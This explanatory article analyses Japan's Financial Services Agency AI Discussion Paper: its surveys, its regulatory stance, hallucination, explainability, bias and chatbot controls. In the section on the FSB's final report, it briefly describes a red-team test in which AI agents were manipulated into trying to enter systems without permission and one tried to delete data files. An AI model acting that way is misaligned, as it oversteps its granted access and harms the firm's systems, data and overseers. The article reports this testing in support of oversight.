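# The AI Discussion Paper of Japan's Financial Services Agency

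## What the FSA published and what it was based on

The Financial Services Agency (FSA; 金融庁 in Japanese) is the government body that regulates Japan's banks, insurers, securities firms and other financial businesses. In March 2025 it published the *AI Discussion Paper (Version 1.0)* (2025), which outlines how those businesses use artificial intelligence, what problems they run into and how the agency plans to respond. On 3 March 2026 it issued a revised text, Version 1.1, in Japanese as *AI ディスカッションペーパー（第 1.1 版）* (2026).

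The discussion paper is not binding, and the FSA says it does not set out the viewpoints from which the agency monitors firms or specific actions it expects of them. The long chapter on problems is based on preliminary analysis. The FSA asks firms not to treat it as a list of problems they must solve before using AI, because the degree of risk depends on the use and on how a firm introduces the system.

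The FSA leans toward encouraging AI use. It expects firms to experiment "without being unduly intimidated by challenges and risks" and warns that those that hold back face a "risk of not taking actions". It also reminds firms that existing law applies whether or not they use AI. The agency leaves open the option of changing laws and guidelines later, and it describes the paper as groundwork for that.

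### The technical terms

The FSA divides AI into two types. Conventional AI learns patterns from data prepared for one task, such as scoring loan applicants or spotting suspicious transfers, and then gives an answer for each new input. The FSA also includes rule-based chatbots in this category if their developers derived complex rules from data. Generative AI learns from very large amounts of material, much of it from the internet, and produces new text, images, audio or video. Large language models, the type that matters most in finance, generate text and can summarise, translate or draft without a firm having to build anything first.

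A general-purpose language model lacks information about a bank's internal rules and product range. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system looks up relevant documents and the model uses them in its answer. One firm in the FSA's examples was testing this with its internal regulations, product brochures and customer FAQs. RAG leaves the model itself unchanged but requires building a database and tuning the search. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen dataset, which adjusts its internal parameters. It requires enough good data and has some computing cost, and the FSA associates it with more consistent output. Another firm was fine-tuning on past customer conversations and fraudulent claims to improve a chatbot. A third, cheaper approach is for staff to put the relevant rules or a few worked examples into the prompt, though long prompts cause problems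 of their own.

Hallucination is output from generative AI that is not based on actual data, though it can read as smoothly as a correct answer. Firms told the FSA it was their main reason for keeping the technology away from customers.

### The survey of autumn 2024

Version 1.0 draws on a voluntary survey that the FSA ran from 3 October to 15 November 2024. Of the 130 firms that replied, about 40% were banks and other deposit-taking institutions. Securities and investment businesses made up a little over a tenth, as did insurers, and the rest ranged from money lenders to audit firms. The agency also interviewed some financial firms, vendors and outside experts. Ushida (牛田, 2025), a former head of the FSA's innovation office, describes the process in *金融分野の健全なＡＩ利活用の推進に向けた官民連携の方向性*. Firms had asked for plenty of concrete examples, which helps explain why so much of the paper consists of short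 anonymous cases.

More than 90% of respondents used AI. The most common conventional systems were those that turn scanned documents into text, search internal information or handle customer enquiries, but even these were used by fewer than 60% of firms. Generative AI was newer but already more widespread, with over 70% of firms having introduced it to summarise, translate, and check or correct documents. The FSA attributes this to the low cost of starting, since the models are already trained. About half of the firms were using a general-purpose product without customising it.

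Another often-repeated figure is that 71.1% of firms let ordinary employees use generative AI broadly, but the FSA asked only firms that already used AI. Its English summary (FSA, 2025) shortens the finding to "Approximately 70% of FIs" (financial institutions), without saying that it covers only AI users. The published percentages fit a group of 121 firms, of which 86, or about 66% of all 130 respondents, allowed broad use. About 18 more restricted the tools to certain departments. About 69% of the 121 reported that use had held steady or grown since they introduced the tools.

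Most firms used generative AI only for internal work, although more than half said they would consider using it in customer services later. In call centres, it usually helped the employee, who then decided what to tell the caller. New staff gained more from this than experienced staff, and some firms credited it with a large fall in staff turnover, though the FSA gives no figures. Several firms used generative AI to draft internal approval documents, including some that bear on lending decisions, and most of these firms required a person to check the drafts. Only a few firms, including fintech companies, showed a model's output directly to customers, for example as advice on life planning.

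The FSA cautions that the 90% figure holds only for the firms that answered. Firms with an AI project to describe had more reason to fill in a voluntary questionnaire about AI, so the true rate across Japanese finance was probably lower. The agency also published no detailed breakdown by sector or size, citing the uneven number of replies, questions that were not tailored to any sector, and the lack of significant differences between sectors. That lack of significant differences is only weak evidence that the sectors are alike. A little over a tenth of 130 firms is about 15, and with groups that small a real difference could easily go unnoticed. The survey therefore doesn't show whether small regional lenders were close to Tokyo megabanks in their use of AI.

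### The Bank of Japan's figures

Surveys by the Bank of Japan give some idea of how skewed the FSA's sample was. In April and May 2024, the bank asked deposit-taking and some other institutions about AI. About 60% already used conventional AI and about 30% used generative AI, according to results the FSA quotes in a footnote. The generative AI figure rose to about 60% with trials included, and to about 80% with firms that were still considering it.

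The Bank published a newer survey in August 2026, in an annex to its Financial System Report, *金融システムレポート別冊「金融機関における生成AIの利用状況とリスク管理」*. It covered 150 of the institutions that do business with the Bank. According to *Financial AI in-house* (Yokota, 2026), 79.3% were using generative AI and a further 11.3% were running trials. The headline figure in Central Banking's *Over 90% of Japan's financial institutions use GenAI* includes both groups. The article adds that most respondents found the technology usable but in need of improvement in all areas.

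The "over 90%" results from the FSA in 2024 and the Bank of Japan in 2026 measure different things. The FSA counted firms using any kind of AI, including tools as simple as a document scanner. The Bank of Japan counted only firms using generative AI, and its figure exceeds 90% only when firms that are still trialling it are included.

A fairer comparison is limited to generative AI in actual use. The Bank found that about 30% of institutions were using it in spring 2024 and 79.3% in 2026. Among the FSA's respondents in autumn 2024, the figure was roughly 80%, counting firms with either restricted or broad use. Keen adopters were probably overrepresented among those respondents, since it is hard to believe that adoption rose by 50 points in half a year and then stayed flat for well over a year. The mix of sectors and the wording of the questions will also have played some part. The Bank's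 two surveys are the better guide to the trend, and they show rapid growth over about two years.

Customer-facing use has changed less. Yokota notes that the Bank's 2026 survey separates internal tasks, such as drafting and transcription, from showing AI output to customers, and that institutions remained cautious about the latter.

### The forum of 2025 and Version 1.1

The FSA planned the revision almost from the start. At the first meeting of its AI Public-Private Forum, on 18 June 2025, the agency presented the secretariat's briefing slides, *事務局説明資料* (2025), which scheduled meetings until December and an updated paper for March 2026. It invited financial firms, model developers, vendors, academics, other ministries and foreign regulators to the forum. Many readers of Version 1.0 had asked to hear how other firms were managing, and the agency wanted to turn its first list of issues into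 policy, including clearer statements of how existing rules apply.

The banks' position at that first meeting still matched the survey. The Japanese Bankers Association (全国銀行協会, 2025) reported that its members had moved from conventional AI to generative AI for drafting proposals and searching internal procedures, but that direct services to customers remained limited because of the risks.

By the end of the year the FSA had revised its account. It concluded that firms were adopting AI very quickly and that some were offering or considering customer-facing services, within a narrow scope and under set conditions. One participant described an avatar that had been answering enquiries and helping with procedures such as changes of address since August 2025. The agency also judged that common risk management practices were beginning to form through trial and error. These findings come from what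 participants chose to present, so they show that such services exist but give little indication of how many firms run them.

The most visible change in Version 1.1 is how it arranges the problems. Version 1.0 grouped them by technology, according to whether a problem was common to both families of AI, harder with generative AI, or new with it. Version 1.1 separates problems that the firm as a whole has to solve from those that belong to a single AI system.

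| Problem | Group in Version 1.0 | Group in Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Common to both kinds of AI | Firm-wide |
| Outside vendors | Common to both kinds of AI | Firm-wide |
| Return on investment | Common to both kinds of AI | Firm-wide |
| Model risk management | Harder with generative AI | Firm-wide |
| Information security and cybersecurity | Harder with generative AI | Firm-wide |
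| Specialist staff and training | Harder with generative AI | Firm-wide |
| Explainability | Harder with generative AI | Single system |
| Fairness and bias | Harder with generative AI | Single system |
| Personal information | Harder with generative AI | Single system |
| Hallucination | New with generative AI | Single system |
| Financial crime | New with generative AI | Firm-wide |
| Stability of the financial system | New with generative AI | Separate heading |
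| Governance and internal AI rules | Separate section | Firm-wide |
| Compliance with specific rules | No heading | Single system |

In practice, the new order groups the problems by who has to deal with them. Management handles hiring, vendor contracts and security, and the team that runs a chatbot is responsible for that chatbot's mistakes.

The last row of the table covers new material, in which the FSA gives its views on questions firms had raised about how particular laws apply to AI. Tani's (谷, 2026) analysis for the Daiwa Institute of Research, *金融分野における AI 規制の在り方*, lists these answers among the main points of the revision, along with measures to reduce risk in customer-facing services, more emphasis on data management and an outlook on AI agents.

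An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to reason and acts on its own towards a set goal. Forum participants hoped that several agents working together could automate many financial processes, and cited Japan's labour shortage as a reason to try. The FSA reports this as an expectation, and its overview of agents includes no results from their use in a financial firm.

Version 1.1 keeps the adoption figures from the autumn 2024 survey, and the FSA has added that year to the headings of the chapters concerned. The figures for how many Japanese firms use AI were already well over a year old when Version 1.1 came out.

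In its announcement, *Publication of AI Discussion Paper (Version 1.1)* (2026), the FSA again called the analysis preliminary and asked for comments by email. Yokota still treated Version 1.1 as the reference text in October 2026. Meanwhile, the agency's dealings with the industry had turned to the more urgent threat of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Jiji Press reports in *Japan to Set up Panel to Address Risks from Claude Mythos* (2026) that in April the financial services minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced a joint working group on the most advanced AI models, after concern that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could help attackers find weaknesses in banks' systems. Kashiwamura (柏村, 2026) recounts in *金融機関は AI 攻撃を AI で防げるのか* that a month later the FSA and the Bank of Japan jointly asked financial institutions to take short-term measures against such threats.

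## Whether avoiding AI is a risk, and whether existing rules are enough

In the discussion paper, the FSA takes two positions that are open to dispute: that a firm runs a risk by avoiding AI, and that existing financial rules are, for now, the right basis for controlling the technology.

### The case for adopting AI

The FSA compares AI to the internet. When the internet opened to commercial use about 30 years ago, using it for financial transactions was almost unthinkable because connections were slow and nobody had solved the problems of security and fraud. It has since become a core technology of finance. In Version 1.1, the FSA writes that AI may do the same over the medium to long term and could change how financial firms compete. If so, a firm that did not adopt AI would fall behind and find it hard to offer good services.

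The argument applies especially to small firms. Generative models come trained, so a small lender with few specialists can start using one to draft documents or develop software. The FSA expects this to ease labour shortages and raise productivity substantially. In March 2026 it was planning a publicly funded trial in which regional institutions would use generative AI to answer customers' questions and look up companies' financial results for staff. The agency intends to check these uses for legal and compliance problems and share what it learns with other regional institutions.

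### The case for waiting

A cautious firm can argue that it has more to lose from AI than to gain, because drafting a document faster saves some staff time, while one wrong answer to a customer can damage a bank's reputation. The FSA treats the social acceptance of AI as a measure of that reputational risk. Citing a February 2025 Cabinet Office report, it says the share of people who think AI is safe to use under current rules and laws is markedly lower in Japan than abroad, but it does not give the percentages.

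Returns are uncertain too. Vendors of generative AI usually charge by use, so costs rise as staff use a tool more. A system may be out of date soon after a firm installs it, or its benefits may appear only once staff have learned to work with it. Firms told the FSA that this uncertainty made it hard to win internal agreement, and some pay for AI from a central digital budget because individual departments cannot justify the expense. Participants in the 2025 forum doubted that hours saved, the usual measure for digital projects, suits AI that changes a whole process. Many firms instead count users or frequency of use, which doesn't measure whether the firm earns anything from the tool.

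The forum also heard that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots worldwide had not moved from trial to live operation, a figure the FSA repeats in Version 1.1. It comes from *The GenAI Divide: State of AI in Business 2025*, a July 2025 report by MIT NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

The figure is a poor guide to what Japanese banks should expect. It covers companies in general, and the FSA does not say how the researchers chose them or what they counted as a pilot. Firms run pilots partly to find out which ideas to drop, so a trial that goes no further is not always wasted money. The figure also seems inconsistent with the FSA's own survey, in which most firms already used general-purpose tools regularly. The two would be easier to reconcile if the figure mainly reflected systems built for a particular task, but the FSA's one-sentence summary does not make this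 clear. The forum's practical lesson is more useful than the percentage: a firm gains little by adding a general model to an unchanged process, and has to adapt the system to the work and prepare its data and staff.

### What waiting costs

The FSA gives reasons for its warning about holding back from AI, but it does not measure the harm from waiting. To do so, it would have to follow similar firms that adopted AI at different times and compare their costs, losses and service. The agency noticed that firms whose managers took more interest in AI tended to be further along in adopting it. That helps explain why some firms adopt AI sooner, but it is not evidence that they do better as a result.

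The comparison with the internet can also support waiting. The FSA says the internet became useful for finance only after the technology improved, so a bank that waited through the slow and insecure years may have lost little. The agency also opens Version 1.1 by noting that AI has gone through repeated cycles of boom and disappointment.

The point about small firms has a similar weakness. If a ready-trained model is easy to introduce now, it will probably be just as easy in two years, when the models will be better. The slow part is the preparation. About half of the firms in the FSA's survey had trouble obtaining enough training data or keeping up its quality. One firm tried RAG and saw no improvement in accuracy because its files still included outdated internal rules. Another said it first had to move its work off Excel. A small lender has fewer people for such jobs, and the FSA acknowledges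 in its conclusion that small institutions tend to fall behind as the technology changes. The main danger for them is probably delaying this groundwork, which doesn't require showing AI answers to customers.

Avoiding AI is most clearly dangerous in fraud detection, since criminals will use AI whether or not banks do. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks to the financial system for the G20, raised the risk of not adopting AI in draft guidance in June 2026. In its *Response to Consultation*, Better Markets praised the FSB's "important observation that not adopting AI can itself create risk", with fraud and financial-crime monitoring as the example. Better Markets campaigns for stricter financial regulation in the United States, so its agreement carries some weight.

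Even in detecting money laundering, adopting AI does not guarantee a benefit. Some Japanese firms built their own models and then decided not to use them because the firms had too little data to make them accurate enough. Others in the same line of business were developing models jointly.

The FSB's draft left the decision on adopting AI to each firm. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026), the first four practices in the draft inform that decision, including how to adopt an AI technology and at what scale. This approach is easier to defend than a general warning against avoiding AI, because the harm from waiting differs greatly between uses such as fraud monitoring and customer chatbots.

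### How the FSA applies existing rules

The FSA calls its stance technology-neutral, meaning that a bank has the same duties when a language model answers a customer as when an employee does. In Version 1.1, the agency says it will start by clarifying how existing laws, supervisory guidelines and principles apply to AI. It will then talk with firms to check whether those requirements are clear enough and cover the risks. If it finds a serious gap, it will first consider revising principles or guidelines. It does not rule out legislation, but it follows a government policy of reserving legislation for problems that firms are unlikely to solve voluntarily.

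That policy comes from the Cabinet Office report that the FSA also cites for the public's low confidence in current rules. The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025 to encourage AI research and use. The government set up a strategy headquarters in September, and in December it adopted a basic plan and guidelines on appropriate development and use.

Changing guidelines before laws makes sense for a technology that changes this fast, but the FSA does not define a serious gap or say when it will report whether it has found one. Its clarifications are also uneven. In the 2024 survey, firms most wanted to know how the rules on personal information, IT governance, model risk management and cybersecurity apply to AI. The FSA generally replies that it will encourage firms to follow the existing rules on each, which does not tell them much about what those rules require. Version 1.1 does answer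 some narrower questions, such as when brokers may share customers' data with a system developer and when an AI recommendation counts as soliciting an investment.

### The case for AI-specific requirements

A regulator could instead write requirements specifically for AI. The best argument for this is that a firm cannot tell from general duties when it has done enough. Generative models can give different answers to the same question, their suppliers update them often, and there is no settled way to measure their performance. Some firms told the FSA that their existing methods could not capture all the risks, and some hoped that the authorities or an industry body would eventually issue guidelines. Many also said that worries about regulation made them hesitate to use AI. If so, specific requirements could increase adoption by making clear what is allowed.

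The public's lack of confidence also supports this view. The FSA presents it as an obstacle to adoption, but the finding is about whether people think AI is safe under current rules and laws, so telling sceptical customers that those rules already apply is unlikely to reassure them.

Singapore has been moving toward specific requirements in stages. Its financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, agreed with the industry on principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018. It published an information paper on managing the risks of AI models in December 2024, and in November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk management for financial institutions. Those guidelines were still a draft when the FSA described them in March 2026.

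The European Union went further and passed a law, the AI Act, in 2024. The Act sorts AI systems by risk and puts stricter requirements on high-risk systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. It covers financial institutions, and the EU expects financial supervisors to enforce it consistently with existing financial law.

The EU's experience also shows the difficulties of legislating. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules that apply to financial institutions, as part of a drive to simplify regulation. This was still a proposal when the FSA described it in March 2026. The European Banking Authority was also planning further work on how the Act fits with existing banking rules, so European banks still faced the question that Japanese banks put to the FSA, even with a special law.

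Britain and the United States are closer to Japan's approach. Britain relies on its existing regulators and laws, and lets firms test AI in live conditions under supervision. In 2025 the United States withdrew a proposed securities rule on predictive data analytics and a consumer regulator's circular on AI in lending decisions.

Singapore's approach is the more realistic alternative for Japan. The FSA has said it would turn to guidelines first if it found a serious gap in existing rules, so it differs from Singapore mainly in waiting for a gap to appear. Firms have told the agency that their usual controls do not fit generative AI, which is a fair reason to start drafting guidelines now.

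### What the "safe harbors" offer

A legal safe harbor usually protects a firm from liability if it meets certain conditions, but the FSA uses the term for something weaker. In Version 1.0, the FSA promises to "provide safe harbors by clarifying the application of regulations", and Version 1.1 retains that promise. The FSA also says it will avoid unduly discouraging firms and will work through problems by dialogue. It sets no conditions under which a firm would be safe from penalties, so the protection depends on how well the FSA clarifies the regulations.

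Firms can take legal questions about innovative services to the FinTech Support Desk, which the FSA opened in 2015. By December 2025 it had taken 2,603 inquiries, or roughly 250 a year. These cover every kind of financial innovation. The FSA does not say how many concerned AI, though it mentions chatbots, investment advice and insurance processing among the subjects.

The desk does not answer in writing, because the FSA wants it to be quick. A firm that wants a written answer has to use another route, such as the government's procedure for resolving legal "grey zones" under the Industrial Competitiveness Enhancement Act. An oral answer may be enough for a firm deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing, but it leaves the firm with no official document to show its board or an inspector. Other firms with the same question also learn nothing from it.

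The FSA also runs a FinTech Proof-of-Concept Hub, which assigns a team to help firms with unprecedented trials. The hub publishes the results, including any legal conclusions, so other firms can learn from them. But the only AI project the agency lists dates from 2018, well before firms took up generative AI. That project tested whether AI could check sales conversations for compliance breaches and pick out customer complaints from records.

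### Whether a non-binding paper creates expectations

Version 1.1 gives examples of how firms reduce risk in customer-facing AI services, including testing a system before release, telling customers they are dealing with AI, and keeping records of the conversations. The FSA says it will refer to these examples when other firms ask for advice on using AI, despite its disclaimer about monitoring viewpoints and expected actions.

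The paper supposedly does not contain viewpoints (*mesen*, 目線), but the FSA uses the same word when it introduces the examples, reporting that a certain common *mesen* is forming among firms. A bank that ignored all of the practices in these examples and then misled a customer would find it hard to argue that it could not have known about them.

Voluntary guidance has become firmer before. The Center for Financial Industry Information Systems, which issues security standards for Japanese financial firms' computer systems, published its views on AI in September 2024 and drew on them to add AI items to its standards six months later. Many firms told the FSA they had consulted the government's AI guidelines for business when writing their internal rules. Abroad, the law firm Skadden, in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), advised clients to compare their governance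 with the Financial Stability Board's draft because it was likely to influence supervisors, even though it created no new international standards.

The paper probably creates expectations, though they are mild and carry no penalty. The FSA is more open about its expectations for adoption. Both versions have a section on what the FSA expects of businesses, and it asks them to redesign their processes around AI, look for new uses and involve senior management. The FSA would be more consistent if it said just as plainly which risk controls it regards as normal.

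### The FSB's final report

The FSB did something similar in its final report of 15 October 2026, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*. Its June consultation (FSB, 2026) offered a "menu" of 12 practices. The final version also has 12, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026): four on governance across a firm and eight on managing AI systems from risk assessment onward. The practices are voluntary, and smaller firms and lower-risk uses may need fewer safeguards.

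Much of the FSB's position fits the FSA's approach. The FSB recommends that firms build AI risks into their existing risk management, and it avoids binding standards. It also gives cautious firms some new support. According to DIGIT, the FSB's list of risks includes employees losing their skills, and one of its case studies comes from a large life insurer that tested AI agents. The testers manipulated agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

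The FSB has strengthened its advice on agents since June. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FSB now recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The FSB also removed a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

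Version 1.1 has nothing as definite. It includes forum participants' hopes for automation and one firm's account of building a platform to monitor agents and manage their permissions, but no advice on when a person should approve an agent's actions.

The FSB changed its position on "synthetic employees" in four months. A legislature could hardly have corrected a statute that quickly, which supports the FSA's preference for guidance over law. It is a weaker reason for leaving the guidance vague. The FSA has said it will consider FSB publications when shaping its own policy, and a good place to start would be specifying when AI agents need approval.

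## Wrong, unexplained and unfair outputs

Because the FSA leaves AI under the existing rules, each firm must work out its own way to catch wrong answers, explain decisions and notice when a system treats some customers worse than others. The survey and the 2025 forum give a fair picture of what firms are trying, but little information about how well it works.

### Why models hallucinate

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, given the prompt and what it has written so far. This process doesn't check whether the finished sentence is true. A model that was never given a particular bank's early repayment fee has still been trained on thousands of sentences about fees, so it can produce a figure that looks normal but is wrong.

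RAG helps because it gives the model the relevant page, so the model can restate a correct figure. But the search picks documents that resemble the question, and an expired fee table resembles it as closely as the current one. One firm told the FSA that when an archive holds a lot of old material, the search returns the old version more often than the new one, which makes errors more likely. Choosing the wrong documents to search can also cause errors. If the search covers product brochures but not the fee schedule, the model has no correct fee to restate and may invent one.

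An answer that accurately repeats an expired rule is not a hallucination under the FSA's definition, because it comes from a real document. It still misinforms the customer, but the remedy is to delete the outdated file from the archive, not to use a better model.

Most firms assume that some errors will always remain and rely on a person to catch them. Some require employees to judge every AI-generated answer before passing it to a customer or sales agent. Others have the system attach the source document to its answer and instruct it to report when the search finds nothing. The instruction to report an empty search takes very little effort to add and directly addresses the model's tendency to fill gaps with made-up information.

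### Whether human error is a fair comparison

The FSA thinks firms can be bolder with AI. It argues that people make wrong judgments too, so it may not be appropriate to demand that AI never be wrong, as one might of a conventional system that follows strict rules. It says firms should instead consider what the AI is used for, the state of the technology and how much error the public will accept.

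Human call centre staff would also fail a standard of no errors. If they are the benchmark, a firm needs to know whether the model makes fewer or less harmful mistakes than an employee doing the same job, but the FSA gives no error rates for either.

A model's error can also reach more customers than an employee's. An employee who misremembers a fee misleads only the callers they serve, whereas a chatbot with the wrong fee table can mislead everyone who asks until someone fixes it. But the firm can keep every chatbot conversation, trace the customers who got the wrong answer and correct the fault once, which is much easier than correcting the habits of forty employees. A fair comparison therefore has to include how many customers one fault can reach and how soon anyone would notice.

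Human review offers limited protection against errors. Reviewers can catch an error only if they know the right answer or check it, and the new call centre staff who gain most from AI assistance are the least likely to recognise a bad suggestion. A reviewer who has approved many good drafts in a row will probably read the next one less closely. Showing the source passage beside the draft makes checking quicker, but doesn't help if the passage is out of date.

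Review also takes time. In *Legal Risk Management and Governance Framework for the Use of AI*, a newsletter from the law firm Nishimura & Asahi, Fukuoka and Yamamoto (2025) warn that involving people at every step may undermine the benefits of AI. For services that show AI output directly to customers, they suggest either human oversight or a clear warning about hallucination. Unlike oversight, a warning leaves the checking to the customer, who usually knows less than the bank's staff.

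### Explaining a decision

A deep-learning model combines its inputs through so many adjustable numbers that even its developers have trouble explaining why it gave a particular result. Generative AI models are harder to explain because they are larger and respond to free-form text, sound and images.

Firms described practical problems with unexplained outputs. Internal auditors can struggle to follow up when a model flags abnormal data without showing why. Sales branches may ignore a list of promising customers if nobody can tell them how the system chose the names. One firm added a column of reasons to its list. Another used an outside vendor's tool to see which factors contributed most to its credit model's results, and a third was developing a way to explain its fraud detection model.

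In Version 1.0, the FSA wrote that firms need to give consumers an adequate explanation when an AI-based decision harms them. It cited the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's September 2023 guidance, which told lenders to give accurate and specific reasons for refusing credit even if they used a black-box model. After the United States withdrew that guidance, the FSA removed both the statement and the citation from this part of the paper in Version 1.1.

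The FSA asks firms that use AI for important decisions, such as lending, to make sure they can verify and explain the reasoning themselves. They should check what data the model was trained on, which documents it retrieved, what prompt it received, and whether they are properly recording and monitoring its outputs.

An investigator could use these records to discover, for example, that a loan memo relied on last year's accounts. They are less useful to the applicant, who wants to know which fact led to the refusal. A language model's own explanation is not a reliable substitute, because the model generates it in the same way as the original answer and can get it wrong too.

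The FSA doesn't explain why it dropped the passage about consumers. The withdrawal of the American guidance would be a poor reason, since it did not repeal the credit law behind that guidance. Japanese lenders can still follow the older standard voluntarily, and can start with tools that show which factors most affected a credit score. A lender should not let a model decide on an application if it cannot give the applicant a specific reason for the decision.

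The FSA considers full explainability extremely difficult for generative AI in general. It tells firms to aim for *nattokukan* (納得感), a feeling among customers and staff that the outcome makes sense. That goal is reasonable for a list of sales prospects but weak for a loan decision, because people can feel satisfied with a bad explanation.

### Bias in models and in their instructions

Bias often enters a conventional model through its data. If a bank has made few loans in a region, the model has little data to learn from there. If loan officers used to refuse applicants from that region more often than the applicants' finances justified, the model can learn to do the same. The FSA points out that such problems can also affect staff appraisals and hiring.

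In Version 1.0, the FSA was particularly worried about bias in language models, because their size makes it hard to find out why a bias appears and training on limited or unbalanced data can strengthen it. In Version 1.1, it discusses the data problem mainly for conventional AI. It says general-purpose models are relatively unlikely to cause unfairness themselves, although prompts and reference data can still do so. It cites no study to support this more relaxed view.

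This makes some sense, because a general-purpose model has not learned from one bank's lending history and so has not picked up that bank's past biases. But it has learned from the internet, which contains many other biases.

In *生成 AI が個人の金融行動に及ぼす影響とは*, a review of foreign studies, 鄭 (2026) reports that generative AI gives people different financial advice depending on their gender, financial literacy and experience with AI, which could lead to long-term differences in wealth. Some of these differences in advice may come from how people phrase their questions, which would fit the FSA's point about prompts. The findings are a reason not to assume that a general-purpose model is neutral, but they concern advice to individuals and do not show how a language model would treat loan applications.

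The question already matters for lending, because some firms use generative AI to draft internal approval documents from earlier ones. If the earlier documents describe certain kinds of borrower more sceptically, the new drafts may too, even if the model itself has no such tendency.

A firm can check for unfair outputs without understanding how the model works. It can submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's gender, and repeat the test enough times to allow for the model's normal variation. This will not reveal every problem, because a detail such as occupation can stand in for gender. The firm therefore also needs to compare actual results across groups of customers.

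Firms told the FSA that they lacked clear measures of fairness and found it hard to judge the accuracy and cost of the many bias detection tools on sale. The agency says they need a consistent way to find and correct bias early, but does not propose one. It usefully points out that if a model trained on historical data turns out to be unfair, the people whose decisions it learned from may have been unfair too, and that the firm should review its existing process.

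### Sorting uses by risk

Firms cannot give every AI tool the same scrutiny. At the 2025 forum, the FSA heard of a firm that lets business units approve low-risk uses, such as internal efficiency tools, with a checklist. A specialist department at the firm examines higher-risk uses, such as customer-facing services, before they start.

Classifying AI uses as internal or customer-facing is convenient but can be misleading. A draft lending memo stays inside the bank, but it can affect a customer far more than a chatbot that gives out branch opening hours. Fukuoka and Yamamoto suggest also considering how much a person is involved, what data the system handles, how complex and explainable the model is, whether it could be unfair, and whether an outside company built it.

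The AI Discussion Paper points out that banks usually calculate risk from historical losses and assumed probabilities. New uses of AI have little history, so firms may have to use judgment to sort them into broad risk categories. A firm could start by asking what would happen to a customer if the output were wrong and nobody noticed.

### Model risk management

The FSA's *Principles for Model Risk Management* (2021) already give banks a method for controlling models that could produce misleading results. They define a model broadly enough to include quantitative systems with qualitative inputs or outputs. They identify two main sources of risk: basic errors in a model and the use of a sound model for an unsuitable purpose.

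The process starts with an inventory of the models a firm uses, is developing or has recently retired. The firm rates each model's risk to decide how strictly and how often to test it. Developers test the model and document its assumptions and limits. A separate risk team then validates it and can approve it, restrict its use or reject it. Once the model is in use, its owners monitor it and the risk team revalidates it. A material change calls for further validation. Internal auditors check whether the whole process works.

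The principles apply only to systemically important banks, including some Japanese subsidiaries of foreign ones, though the FSA may extend them. In Version 1.1, the agency suggests that firms using AI set up some basic controls of this kind, such as a list of their important AI models.

Generative AI makes almost every step of model risk management harder. A bank can compare a credit model's predictions with actual defaults, but an all-purpose assistant is used for hundreds of tasks, most without a single correct answer. The assistant's answers also vary, so one successful test proves little. A vendor's update can be a material change that the bank did not decide to make.

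Some firms said these difficulties would make it harder to investigate an incident and establish who was responsible. Others were extending their existing policies to generative AI or trying specialist testing tools. A sensible minimum would be for a firm to run a fixed set of realistic questions many times before launch and again after every vendor update. It could then compare failure rates, which are more informative than a single pass or fail.

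American firms have more detailed guidance. Tani describes a framework published in February 2026, led by the US Treasury with the participation of the Federal Reserve and more than 100 financial institutions. It contains 230 control objectives, adjusted to a firm's stage of AI adoption. It is not binding, but Tani expects it to become a practical benchmark for supervisors, and thinks Japan still needs to define AI risks and firms' legal duties more clearly. But Fukuoka and Yamamoto warn that rigid checklists can shift attention from reducing risk to completing procedures. A shorter list for Japan, limited to high-risk uses, would partly address both concerns.

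### A chatbot that must not promise a profit

Version 1.1 groups its examples for customer-facing services under four headings. The FSA's *Overview of Revisions to AI Discussion Paper (Version 1.1)* (2026) gives their English names as "Design & Pre-testing", "Appropriate customer guidance & Risk warnings", "Review & Monitoring" and "Governance". One example is a system that must not tell an investor that a product is sure to make money.

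**Design and testing.** The firm can instruct the chatbot never to present a gain as certain, restrict it to approved documents, choose a more capable model and filter its answers. The FSA describes these measures as layers, and the firm needs several because each will miss some errors. A filter that blocks the words "sure profit" will miss a paraphrase, or a "yes" when a customer asks whether the fund is certain to go up. The filter therefore has to check the question along with the answer.

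Testing has to be extensive. If the chatbot makes a forbidden promise in one conversation out of 1,000, a test of 100 conversations would miss the fault about 90% of the time. The firm would need to test about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. With 10,000 customer conversations a month, the chatbot would make about ten such promises. The forum also heard a case for starting with routine procedures and moving to financial transactions only after gaining experience, which would limit the damage from faults that testing misses.

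**Explanation to customers.** Before the conversation starts, the firm can tell customers that AI will answer and may make mistakes, though this general warning does not cancel a specific promise made later in the conversation. The firm can show the source of each answer, use diagrams or video where text is hard to follow, and let customers switch to a person at any time. It can also hold the conversation at each stage until the customer has shown that they understand it. These measures address real misunderstandings, such as the mistaken belief 鄭 reports among some people in Britain that a public body would compensate them if AI advice went wrong.

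**Monitoring.** The firm can store conversations, especially in high-risk situations, check them for improper answers and contact the affected customers. It can also count how often the chatbot recommends each product, because a system may favour the firm's own funds without saying anything false. The FSA's examples include documenting how the system makes recommendations and having a third party review it.

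For governance, senior managers set the goal, in this case that the chatbot never promises a customer a certain profit, and staff adjust the controls as the technology changes. The examples do not specify how many failures should lead a firm to stop the service or who has the authority to stop it. A firm should decide both before launch, when there is less pressure to keep the chatbot running.

Japanese brokers must not present an uncertain gain as certain when soliciting an investment, whether they use a salesperson or a chatbot. A firm would therefore have a weak defense if it argued that people make mistakes too. A low failure rate may show that the firm took care, but each promise of a certain gain would still be a problem.

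### When advice becomes solicitation

Several of a broker's duties depend on whether it is "soliciting" (勧誘) a customer. The Financial Instruments and Exchange Act, Japan's main securities law, does not define the term. The FSA uses the common interpretation, which covers conduct aimed at drawing a particular person into a financial transaction. It says the same interpretation applies to AI, and that whether a particular use counts as soliciting depends on the facts of each case.

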